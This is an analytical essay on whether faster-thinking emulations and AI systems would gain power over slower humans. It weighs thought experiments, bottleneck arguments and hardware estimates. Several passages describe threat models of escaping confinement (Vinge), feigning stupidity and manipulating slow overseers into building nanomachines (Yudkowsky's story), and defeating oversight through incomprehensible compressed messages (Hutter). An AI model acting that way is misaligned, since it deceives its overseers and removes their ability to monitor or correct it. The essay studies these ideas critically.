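# Speed as a source of power: fast minds and slower humans

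## What it means for one mind to be faster than another

The speed of a mind is the amount of thinking it does in a given amount of clock time. Human minds differ little in speed. Some people are quicker than others at arithmetic or banter, but nobody can do in an afternoon the thinking that takes others a year. A mind running on a computer might be able to, because its speed would depend on the hardware and on how well the software used it, and engineers can improve both. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have therefore asked what would happen if such minds existed alongside people who still thought at the usual human speed.

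Much of the discussion of fast minds concerns power. A fast mind could think longer before each decision, reply first in a negotiation, and act before slower people noticed. It would still have to wait for experiments to run, ships to arrive and officials to sign. Steps like these, which faster thinking does not shorten, are bottlenecks. How far they cancel the advantages of speed is an open question. The answer matters for human oversight of fast minds, which is the ability to see what they are doing, judge it, and stop or change it in time. It also matters for political voice, a group's ability to influence collective decisions before they become final.

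### Subjective time and calendar time

A mind's speedup, *s*, is how many times faster it thinks than a biological human. Calendar time is the time on ordinary clocks, and interest, rent, contracts and physical processes all run on it. Subjective time measures how much thinking a mind does, and equals *s* multiplied by calendar time. At *s* = 1,000, a mind lives 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year, so each subjective year takes just under nine hours of calendar time.

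| Speedup (*s*) | One-day wait for a reply | 30-day public consultation | Four-year term of office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 300 days | 40 years |
| 1,000 | about 2.7 years | about 82 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | about 2,700 years | about 82,000 years | 4 million years |

At a speedup of 10, the fast mind is roughly in the position of a merchant whose correspondents answer by slow post, which is tiresome but manageable. At 1,000, a consultation that gives citizens a month to comment lasts about as long as a human life for the fast mind. At a million, one term of office lasts longer than our species has existed. The human brain takes up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image, according to *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018), which is up to 100 subjective seconds at *s* = 1,000. This processing time is one part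 of a person's response delay, the calendar time a party needs before it can answer an offer, an event or an attack. For a parliament, the delay may be months.

The table shows how much time a fast mind could use, which may be more than it has to experience. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators can slow a digital computer down or halt it for as long as they like. If they halt a program on Monday and restart it on Tuesday, no subjective time passes for it in between. Humans cannot speed up or slow down their own minds in this way.

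### Emulations and AI systems

The literature describes two kinds of machine mind. An emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a society of emulations, calls them "ems". An AI system, as used here, is a machine intelligence that is not a copy of a human brain, and an AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools.

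For an emulation, speedup is clearly defined as the number of seconds of brain activity that the computer works through in one second of clock time. An AI system has no brain-seconds to count, so we can only compare how long the system and a person take to do the same task. The ratio of those times varies with the task, so a single speedup figure for an AI system is at best an average. Current language models can take in several books in seconds, as Genewein and colleagues observe, but their reading speed is a poor guide to how long the same models need to plan a building or settle a dispute.

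A mind's speedup also can't be calculated from the speed of its components alone. Trazzi and Yampolskiy repeat a comparison by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which biological neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second and a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion, or ten million times faster. That does not make the microprocessor a mind with *s* = 10,000,000. Trazzi and Yampolskiy add that clock speed alone does not characterise even a processor's performance, and that the brain does several orders of magnitude more of its work in parallel.

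### Latency and throughput

A computer can use extra hardware in two ways, which Genewein and colleagues call depth and breadth. Depth means running a sequence of steps faster, which shortens latency, the wait for one answer. Breadth means running more steps side by side, which raises throughput, the total work done per unit of time, but may not shorten the wait for any one answer. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to a chapter by Bostrom, illustrates the difference with a search for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one person would.

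How much extra processors speed up a task depends on how far each step relies on the one before. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the economics and ethics of faster computing, gives the example of adding N numbers. One processor takes time proportional to N. With N processors, all the pairs of numbers can be summed at once, then pairs of the results, and so on, which takes time proportional to log N. The trajectories of three bodies under gravity can't be divided up this way, because each position depends on the last. Sandberg calls the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, and extra processors cannot shorten it.

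Suppose a job takes T hours of human thought, C of which form the critical path and must be done in sequence, and *n* copies of a mind work on it at *s* times human speed. Together they do *ns* hours of human thought per hour, so the job takes at least T/(*ns*) hours. The critical path takes at least C/*s* hours, so the job takes at least as long as the larger of the two figures. If T is 1,000 and C is 100, a thousand copies at human speed have the same throughput as one mind at *s* = 1,000, but the copies need at least 100 hours, however well they cooperate, while the single mind needs one hour.

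Human organisations have high throughput but rather poor latency. *Superintelligence 5* remarks that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them. If someone steals chewing gum from a large shop, an employee can try to stop the thief, but no faster than a person protecting their own gum. Any intelligence the company itself adds went into its procedures beforehand, perhaps over months or years. A fast mind may therefore have a greater speed advantage over a human institution than over a single human.

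### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways in which an intellect could far exceed the human one. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", in the definition quoted by Trazzi and Yampolskiy. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which the book gives the simplest example, an emulation running on fast hardware. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and the quality of its thinking is vastly better, roughly as human thinking is better than that of other animals. *Superintelligence 5* compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more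 cakes, and baking better cakes.

A mind can have one form of superintelligence without another. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, who propose limiting an AI system's hardware as a safety measure, concede that a system held to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent. Conversely, a very fast copy of a mediocre chess player would have more time to study the board but no more skill. How much the extra time helps will differ between chess and, say, theoretical physics. According to the reading guide's summary of Bostrom, the three forms suit different tasks, but each could eventually produce the others, so in the long run they could all do the same things. For example, a speed superintelligence might spend subjective centuries designing a better mind.

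The guide also suggests that anything a collective can do, a comparably fast single mind can do at least as well, since it can take the parts of a job in turn and loses nothing to communication. It then offers a counterexample to itself, which is that groups often contain a diversity of knowledge and approach that one person lacks. (A fast mind might vary its approach over time, but it would have to know how.)

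Forecasts about AI usually describe the three forms together. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a hypothetical "country" of some 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, with a time advantage over every other country. A national security adviser alarmed by this scenario could not say whether the threat came from the number of minds, their quality or their speed. The time advantage is also oddly small, since Amodei has AI systems operating hundreds of times faster than humans but gives the country only ten cognitive actions for each human one. Genewein and colleagues likewise set their bar for superintelligence at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Few of these scenarios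 hold the number and quality of the minds fixed, which is necessary to isolate what speed contributes.

### Power, and three routes to it from speed

Power here means getting the outcomes one wants against the wishes of others. This definition leaves out much of what speed is good for. In one of Sandberg's examples, a faster surgeon can operate on more patients, which makes the surgeon more productive without overriding anyone. Productivity may become power later, when the proceeds buy something that other people also wanted, but that step needs its own argument. Speed might lead to power more directly by letting a mind deliberate more on each decision, gain an advantage in negotiation, or act before others can react.

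Deliberation is the most obvious of these. A party with a speedup of 100 and a day to answer has a hundred subjective days to think. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for a call between leaders, and about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. At *s* = 1,000, five minutes is about three and a half subjective days. Sandberg also warns that a decision can only be as good as the information that has arrived, and information travels in calendar time. A fast adviser in Islamabad would have three and a half subjective days to think, but only a few radar reports to work from.

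In negotiation, a fast party could draft an offer, search it for weaknesses and prepare replies to every likely answer while the other side was still thinking. This may not yield better terms. Sandberg says the slowest participant sets the pace of any interaction, and a human who takes a week to reply imposes a wait of about 19 subjective years on a counterpart at *s* = 1,000. Impatient negotiators tend to concede. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the fast party's discount rate, which is how quickly a gain loses value to it with delay, and on whether that rate follows subjective or clock time. If it follows subjective time, the slow side might have the advantage. The fast party might also refuse to wait. Sandberg expects fast systems to have an incentive to talk mostly to one another and limit their contact with humans, which would weaken humans' political voice even if they never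 lost a negotiation.

The remaining route depends on the order of events. In Sandberg's account, time is irreversible, so it often matters whether one event comes before another, such as a diagnosis before the disease turns serious or a new weapon before any defence to it. In his political example, an empire cannot hold a province that can raise an army and dig in before the capital can hear of the revolt and send troops.

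If an action needs *h* hours of human-speed thought and *b* hours of physical work, a mind with speedup *s* completes it in *h*/*s* + *b* hours. The action succeeds as a surprise if that total is less than the other side's response delay. Suppose *h* is 100, *b* is 10 and the response delay is 48 hours. An ordinary human needs 110 hours and is caught, while a mind at *s* = 10 needs only 20 hours and succeeds. A mind at *s* = 1,000 needs about 10 hours, but the extra speed gains it nothing more. If the physical work took 60 hours, no speedup would be enough.

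The benefit of speed therefore tends to rise in jumps, each time a system becomes fast enough to meet another deadline. Sandberg's example is the car airbag, whose control unit must decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash whether to fire. Dedicated electronics could do this by the early 1970s, and faster computing since then has mostly made the decision more sophisticated. So the claim that a mind is a thousand times faster than ours is incomplete unless we know which deadlines it can meet that we can't.

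### Why only relative speed matters

Sandberg observes that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. Something has sped up if more of it happens relative to other things, or if it now comes before something it used to follow. Control also depends on relative speed. A regulator that tracks a moving quantity can lose track of it when the quantity starts to move faster, but if both speed up by the same factor, the regulator works as well as before.

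A mind's speed can be compared with that of other minds or with that of physical processes, and one ratio can change without the other. If every mind on Earth ran at *s* = 1,000, none would gain an advantage over the others, but the physical world would seem a thousand times slower to all of them. Annual harvests and interest payments would seem to come a thousand years apart. Power over other minds depends on the first ratio, while the second determines how much of the minds' work is held up by bottlenecks.

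People worry about the uneven case, where some minds speed up and biological humans stay at *s* = 1. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls the faster minds insiders and the humans outsiders. He suggests that outsiders could for a while record what the insiders do and study it in slow motion, with an increasing lag. The insiders could also, if they wanted, slow down and give the outsiders information as fast as a human brain can absorb it. Hutter expects that before long even this would fail, and intelligent interaction between the groups would become impossible.

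Hutter imagines computing power that grows without limit. A fixed speedup is less extreme, but it can still make a mind hard to oversee. At a pace a human can follow, a recording of one day of a mind running at *s* = 1,000 would take about 2.7 years to watch, and by then the mind would have lived another 2,700 years. Human overseers would have to sample the record or rely on a delegate, meaning a fast system or person that acts for a slower party under its instructions. They could also try to reduce the speed ratio by slowing the faster mind down.

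### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has yet built an emulation, and no existing AI system is simply a sped-up person, so the evidence on what speed alone does is indirect. Thought experiments and engineering estimates come first because they describe what a fast mind could do and how fast one could run, but they cannot show that anyone would lose power to it. Bargaining and economic models come next. They give exact conditions under which the faster side gains, but their conclusions depend on assumptions about patience and about who may move when. Controlled experiments can vary thinking time or reply speed while holding other things steady, though usually in small tasks with modest stakes. The records of financial markets and AI agents involve real stakes and real speed gaps, but the effects of speed are mixed with those of skill, money and numbers. Political history comes last. It is the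 most informative about oversight and voice but the least informative about minds, since the fast and slow parties were all human.

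## Arguments that speed alone gives power

The case that speed gives power rests largely on thought experiments. In most of them, the reader imagines how the world looks to a fast mind, which conveys the size of the advantage better than a table of ratios does. They also depend on assumptions about what the fast mind can do with its extra time, and readers can easily overlook these in a good story.

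### Four thought experiments

In the passage that Milan reproduces, Bostrom describes an emulation at *s* = 10,000 that could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon (four years divided by 10,000 is about three and a half hours). At *s* = 1,000,000, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom also imagines a friend dropping a teacup in front of an observer at *s* = 10,000. He says the observer would watch it fall for several hours, with time to order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. For a drop of one metre, the fall would seem to last about an hour and a quarter.

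This assumes that the emulation keeps its human abilities at high speed and that the work consists of thinking. A philosophy thesis might qualify if the library were digital, but a thesis that needed a season of fieldwork would still take a season. Similarly, the emulation can order a new teacup before the old one lands, but if delivery takes a day, it will wait 27 subjective years. The example therefore supports a claim about intellectual output. To show that the emulation has power over the friend, we must also assume that thinking alone can settle something the friend cares about before he reacts.

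In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argues that speed alone could let a mind escape human control. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He says the prisoner would surely work out how to escape over some years of the prisoner's own time, so confinement is impractical in principle. He calls a mind like the prisoner's, which is fast but no cleverer than a person, "weakly superhuman".

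At that ratio the prisoner could plan for ten years in about five minutes of the masters' time. People serving long sentences also have years to plan, and few of them escape. Vinge's prison is unusual because the guards have no time to change the lock or notice a pattern in the prisoner's requests. However, a guard who takes ten seconds to answer a question keeps the prisoner waiting for 116 subjective days, so a plan that relied on getting to know the guards would be painfully slow for the prisoner. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which is tens of thousands of subjective years.

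In *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, humans are the fast minds. Their average IQ is 140. The stars begin to brighten and dim, one star per second, transmitting binary data. After about four million bits, or a month and a half, the signal stops, and the next batch comes ten years later. Each batch is a picture of another universe, where slow-thinking aliens are simulating the humans' universe. By the fifth picture, human physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see. Over the following ages, humans study the aliens' psychology, pretend to be stupid, get access to the aliens' internet, and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix vials of protein-like material that assembles into tiny machines. Between the aliens' first attempts at conversation and their defeat, three days pass for them and half a billion years for the humans, which implies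 that the humans run about 60 billion times faster.

The story depends on three assumptions: a small amount of data is enough for a thinker with enough time, the slow side can be manipulated through a narrow channel, and the slow side's world already contains laboratories and couriers that will carry out the fast side's instructions. Rational Animations' film version, *That Alien Message* (2024), presents the plot as illustrating the advantages a superintelligence could have even under tight constraints. The story is weak evidence about speed because Yudkowsky also gives the humans nearly every other advantage. Their undergraduates match the aliens' Einsteins, and they have a whole civilisation working on the problem. The last lines credit the victory to being both smarter and faster. Aliens as intelligent as the humans might have been more cautious about connecting them to the internet.

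Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, prefers to make this argument with a video. He infers that digital minds might eventually run ten million times faster than human ones, because transistors are that much faster than neurons. The video shows people slowed down only about a hundredfold, and they hardly seem to move. He suggests that humans would be more like plants or rocks than rivals to minds running ten million times faster. He intends the argument to apply whether a single AI system or a whole economy of them makes the decisions.

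The ten-million figure again compares components rather than minds, but the video comparison requires only a hundredfold difference in speed. The video is misleading because slow-motion footage slows everything in the frame, which in the real case would include the fast mind's own trucks, drills and robot arms. Comparing humans to plants is also misleading, because a plant could not form a plan however much time it had, while slow humans can prepare for things they would be too slow to react to.

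### A fast dog and a fast human

Vinge doubted that speed was the important part of superintelligence. He contrasted weak superhumanity with a strong form that would involve more than a higher clock speed, and asked the reader to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At *s* = 1,000, those thousand years would take one calendar year, and most people would expect the dog to learn a lot about smells but no algebra. Hutter makes the same point by observing that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs are more intelligent than worms and not merely faster.

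Hutter's examples from games show why the value of speed varies so much. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that a child can learn, so a player who thinks a million times longer plays no better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by brute calculation is beyond any computer we could build, so a faster player can always gain something. Many AI programs give measurably better answers the longer they run, but Hutter notes that on realistic learning problems they tend to level off short of the best answer. He adds that a mind which speeds up while its surroundings don't gets less information per hour of thinking. This more reflective mind should make better decisions, but there may be a limit to what it can do with the little it has observed.

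Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, rejects the idea of one scale on which speed carries a mind upward from dog to human to genius. Kelly (2017) complains that technical people, Bostrom among them, treat intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that can simply be turned up. If Kelly is right, extra speed does not translate into a fixed amount of extra intelligence, and a fast mind might far outdo us in contract law but be no better than us at judging character.

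The dog objection is weaker against a fast human. Several times in history, a thousand years of human living has produced a great deal of insight. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to an earlier essay by Kelly, collects cases in which people had the parts of an invention long before anyone assembled them. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first known flight was in 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, around 100 BC, and nobody made machinery of similar complexity for some 1,400 years. *Think Twice* attributes these delays to a lack of thought.

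This evidence counts both for and against speed as a source of power. If inventing the balloon only took more thought, a faster thinker could have supplied it sooner. But the Romans between them did millions of years of thinking and still didn't invent it, so more thinking of the same kind may not have been enough. A mind needs some reason to look in the right place. Speed seems to multiply whatever ability is already there. A fast human would come to every meeting thoroughly prepared and never have to improvise, which is a real advantage over an equally able rival who does.

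### One fast mind against a thousand slow ones

A thousand people match the throughput of one mind at *s* = 1,000 but are slower on work with a long critical path. Their advantage is variety. Suppose only someone with a combination of knowledge that one person in 200 has can solve a problem. A random group of a thousand people has an over 99% chance of including at least one such person, while the fast mind has a 0.5% chance of starting with the right knowledge.

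It could acquire the knowledge, of course. Ten subjective years of study would take under four calendar days. The trouble is that it would have to know what to study, and people often can't tell which gap in their knowledge is holding them up. (A thousand copies of one mind would all have the same gap, so numbers help here only if the minds differ.)

Variety also has a drawback, because varied people must find and read one another's work. In the comments under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader says they compared the growth of science with four lists of significant advances. By this informal count, advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists rose by roughly the same factor. The reader thinks this is because scientists can't absorb most of what other scientists produce. Other commenters reply that earlier generations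 had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, a physicist who worked on graphene, describes a first experiment that many people could have done and later ones that each had to be much harder.

These two explanations have opposite implications for a fast mind. If communication is the problem, a single mind that remembers all its own work could avoid it, and a thousand years of thought in one head would be worth far more than a thousand years spread over a profession. If the easy discoveries have already been made, the fast mind will run out of them just as the profession did, only sooner. The commenters did not settle which explanation is right, and both effects are probably real.

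In a contest for power rather than knowledge, a large group has some advantages that thinking can't provide. A thousand people can be in a thousand places at once, and in a democracy they have a thousand votes. But they have to agree on a plan and keep it secret, which a single mind does without effort. A fast mind can also imitate a crowd to some extent. At *s* = 1,000, it could hold about a thousand conversations at once, giving each person as much attention as another human would.

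### Insiders and outsiders

In the cases so far, the fast party speeds up while the world around it stays slow. Hutter's insiders are a whole society living in a virtual world. If that world speeds up with them, the only change they notice is that the outsiders look slower, "but not dumber", and the speedup alone does the outsiders no harm.

Hutter argues that whether the outsiders suffer depends on where the new computing power comes from. In what he calls an inward explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. The outsiders soon lose track of what is happening, but they keep their land and can watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, the insiders convert more and more matter into computers, and the outsiders have to compete for it. Hutter thinks the outsiders could then only flee, and not for long. They lose here because the insiders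 want the same resources, and the insiders' speed is part of the reason the outsiders can't defend themselves. A fast society that wanted nothing from outside would have little influence.

The inward case could still end human oversight. Hutter argues that slow-motion recordings might not help, however long people studied them, because an efficient society has good reasons to compress its messages, and a perfectly compressed message looks exactly like random noise. He allows that outsiders could understand a recording if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are already fairly near it. He doubts that humans are that near, but says he can't rule it out.

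### The bottleneck objection

The most direct objection to the thought experiments is that thinking is a small part of getting things done. Kelly made it in *Thinkism* (2008), which describes a scenario then circulating among believers in a technological singularity. A newly created AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails rush orders to peptide laboratories, and two days later receives the parts for a first nanoscale machine by courier. Yudkowsky's story ends almost the same way. Kelly predicts that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He says the scenario depends on "a confusion between intelligence and work", and he calls the belief that one can solve problems just by thinking about them "thinkism".

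Kelly's examples are mostly from biology and physics. He argues that nobody could learn how cells age from the existing literature, because it doesn't contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments on living things, which take days or years, and faster thinking does not speed up a cell's metabolism. Similarly, he argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepts that AI will accelerate science but denies that it can do so as fast as it thinks.

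Amdahl's law makes the objection exact. Engineers use it to work out how much faster a whole program will run when they speed up only part of it. If a share *w* of a project is unavoidable waiting and the rest is thinking, then a mind with speedup *s* finishes the project faster by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

If a project would take humans ten years and 20% of that time is waiting, a thousandfold speedup (*s* = 1,000) cuts the eight years of thinking to about three days but leaves the two years of waiting. The project then takes just over two years, so it finishes only about five times faster. However large the speedup, the overall gain cannot exceed 1/*w*, where *w* is the fraction of the original time spent waiting.

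| Share of the project that is waiting | Gain at *s* = 10 | Gain at *s* = 1,000 | Gain at *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

In the first row, increasing the speedup from 10 to a million raises the gain only from 3.6 to 5. Differences in *w* soon matter more than differences in *s*, so two people who agree on how fast a mind is can still disagree widely about what it will achieve.

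Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", extend the objection from laboratories to the economy. Narayanan separates AI methods from the applications built on them and from people's adoption of those applications. He expects even transformative effects to unfold slowly, according to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk by him. In slides for the World Bank, he puts the timescale at decades and lists "speed limits" at every stage, including unreliability, safety, the reorganisation of firms, and changes to laws and norms. Self-driving cars took decades because they had to learn on real roads, and factories had to reorganise their work to benefit from electric motors.

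Some forecasts of very rapid change allow for heavy losses of this sort. According to *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, which reports an estimate by the research organisation Forethought, research capability might grow ten-million-fold in a decade and yield a little over three hundred years of technological progress at current rates. Progress would then average about thirty times its present pace. That would still be an astonishing decade, but the gap between thirty and ten million is enormous. (The estimate counts more and better AI researchers as well as faster ones.)

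### Replies to the objection

The usual reply is that *w* is not fixed, and that a fast mind would use its time to reduce it. At *s* = 1,000, a mind that waits a week for an experimental result has about 19 subjective years to work on this.

A fast mind could run simulations while it waits for experiments. Vinge says that natural selection works by animals trying things out on the world itself, while humans can run what-if experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expects faster minds to take this further. Kelly anticipated this argument and answered that researchers would still have to test their simulations against real cells, which can't be sped up to match. Both could be right, because a good simulation can replace most of the failed trials but not the final test. If simulation replaced nine-tenths of the waiting in the ten-year project and took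 no time to run, a fast mind's total time on the project would fall from two years to about eleven weeks. But it could replace that much only where people already understood the underlying laws, because a simulated cell leaves out anything biologists haven't yet discovered.

A fast mind could also choose its experiments better. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. It also notes that recognition can require very little data, citing a study in which half the participants identified a portrait of Napoleon that was six pixels by seven. Both examples concern the quality of thinking more than its speed, since people recognise faces with specialised abilities that they did not get by pondering. But speed may also help a mind choose experiments, because nineteen years is long enough to list every explanation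 for a result and design the one test that tells them apart.

The same essay proposes running experiments in parallel, as laboratories already do with robots that test many chemical compounds at once. It also cites the Second World War, which brought radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in six years, and gives a subjective estimate that innovation ran three or four times faster than before. However, several of those projects were well under way in 1939. The acceleration came from money, staff and urgency, so it shows that waiting times can be shortened by using resources that a fast mind would first have to obtain.

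The remaining reply is to build faster machines. Speeding up existing ones has limited promise because the energy of a moving part rises with the square of its speed, so a robot arm moving a hundred times faster would need ten thousand times as much energy for each swing. Smaller machines are more promising. An arm a thousandth the length can swing a thousand times as often with its tip moving no faster. The summary of Bostrom in *Superintelligence 5* mentions two ways for a fast mind to cope with a slow world, which are to use small machines or to live in a virtual world. Physical limits still cap how fast small machines can move, but the cap is well above the pace of human hands.

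Somebody would have to make the first small machines with large, slow ones. In Yudkowsky's story, this is the purpose of the vials, and only afterwards can the humans act at what they consider a reasonable speed. Kelly's objection assumes that bottlenecks delay every project, whereas in the story they delay the fast party only once. If the first ten-year project took two years and cut *w* from 20% to 1% for later projects, a second ten-year project would take about 40 days. No experiment has tested whether any technology could reduce waiting this much for all kinds of projects, and both sides argue this point mostly from intuition.

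### Rivalries with few bottlenecks

Amdahl's law compares a fast mind with the same mind at human speed. A rivalry depends on how the two sides compare with each other, so even a modest gain may be decisive. Suppose two parties race to develop the same weapon, and each faces ten years of work, 90% of which is waiting. Infinitely fast thinking would make one side only about 11% faster overall, but that side would finish a year ahead. Hutter makes a similar point about sport, where a split second can decide a race and the winner takes everything, though he admits the analogy is weak. In a market with room for several suppliers, a year's lead might be worth very little.

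The bottleneck objection is weakest when both the contest and its prize consist of information. Examples include trading in electronic markets, breaking into computer systems or defending them, and drafting a long contract that the other side must sign within days. In these cases *w* can be close to zero, so the whole task speeds up almost as much as the thinking does. The objection is strongest in disputes over territory, manufacturing or medicine. Persuasion falls in between, because each listener still takes as long as ever to hear an argument and change their mind, but a fast mind can work on many listeners at once.

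Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their argument about speed limits concerns AI's effects on the labour market, and that their case about misuse rests on a separate argument for making society more resilient. The distinction matters because an economy must reorganise millions of workplaces to benefit from a technology, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the pair, adds that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual.

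Human institutions are slow for some of the same reasons that technology spreads slowly, and their slowness can hurt the slower side as well as protect it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid change would force people to decide difficult questions, such as the rights of digital beings, far faster than their institutions were designed to, with no time for long deliberation or trial and error. If a parliament takes two years to pass a law, a fast mind that needs the law has to wait, but one that only needs the law not to exist can act freely until it passes.

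A bottleneck protects people when the fast party has to pass through it and someone on the slow side can refuse. The aliens in Yudkowsky's story had a chance to refuse, because one of them had to receive the vials and mix them by hand, but he didn't know what he was making and nobody had told him to ask.

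## Estimates of how fast emulations and AI systems can run

The thought experiments use speedups of 100 to 60 billion times, and most don't address what hardware could deliver them. Nobody has an emulation to time, so the speed of emulations has to be estimated from how much computing a brain is thought to need and what physics allows. AI systems can be timed directly, but the measured speed depends a great deal on what counts as finished work.

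### From neurons to speedups

The popular figure of ten million is the speed of one processor relative to one neuron, but a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each neuron has 5,000 connections, called synapses, and sends seven signals a second on average, the brain's synapses handle about three million billion signals every second. A single processor that handled one signal per cycle, at two billion cycles a second, would need about 17 days to work through one second of brain activity, which makes it more than a million times slower than a brain.

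A more useful estimate compares the machine's speed with the whole workload. If a machine performs R operations a second and an emulation needs W operations for each second of brain activity, then *s* = R/W, provided that the machine can keep all its processors busy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent survey of the field. Its online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about ten billion billion operations a second and one to three million gigabytes of memory. If those are the requirements for human speed, *s* = 1,000 would take a thousand times as many operations a second but roughly the same memory.

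W is the main uncertainty in this calculation. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and the candidates include hormones, individual proteins and non-neuronal brain cells. If the extra detail multiplied the work by a thousand, a machine expected to run a mind at *s* = 1,000 would run it at human speed.

### Where brain emulation stands

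Researchers at Fudan University have run a model with 86 billion simulated neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. According to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), one second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired seven times a second on average. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay on the prospects for human emulation, gives the speed as 1/120th of real time, sustained for about five minutes of brain time. Either figure puts *s* at around 0.01. An earlier run on Japan's K computer was much slower, taking 41 minutes to simulate one second of activity with only 1.86 billion neurons, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023).

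Small brain models can already run faster than the biological circuits they simulate. *FPGAFly* (2026), which fits a model of a fruit fly's nervous system onto a single reprogrammable chip, cites a system that runs a model of a small cortical circuit at 20 times biological speed. However, reported speedups are often relative to other software rather than to biology. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), for example, a fly model on a brain-inspired chip ran between 3 and 350 times faster than a standard program simulating the same network.

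None of these programs emulates a particular person. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces a brain's internal causes and effects, and call a model that only matches its outputs a simulation. The Fudan group had no map of anyone's synapses. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan whose resolution, according to Asimov Press, was a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and they gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses it should have. An emulation would need more computation, so the same machine would run it more slowly. Size is becoming less of an obstacle than knowing what to simulate. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator for networks of 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many as in the Fudan model.

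Researchers know far more about the fruit fly, whose brain of about 140,000 neurons they finished mapping in 2024. A widely used model takes its wiring from that map but gives every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure them cell by cell, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука on whether a wiring map is enough to run a brain. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a fly model to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. The company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. After a wave of online videos of virtual flies playing computer games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody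 has uploaded a fly and that most of the demonstrations he could check lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

A human emulation is much further off. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, says it is "likely a few decades away", and the University of Warwick says a synapse-by-synapse map of a human brain is far beyond present technical and economic means. The largest piece anyone has mapped at that resolution is about one cubic millimetre.

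### What speed would cost

Hanson has made the best-known estimate of what a faster emulation would cost. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that thinking twice as fast would cost about twice as much, up to a speedup of perhaps a million, because the brain uses many slow parts working in parallel. Suppose a simulated neuron needs 1,000 updates per second of brain time, and an electronic circuit can do a billion updates a second. The circuit can then simulate a million neurons at human speed or a thousand neurons at *s* = 1,000, so a thousandfold speedup takes a thousand times as many circuits. At *s* = 1,000,000, each neuron has its own circuit, and adding more circuits no longer helps. Beyond roughly that point, Hanson expects each further 1% increase in speed to raise the cost by more than 1%, and by ever larger amounts, without limit, as the speedup approaches a maximum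 of perhaps a billion.

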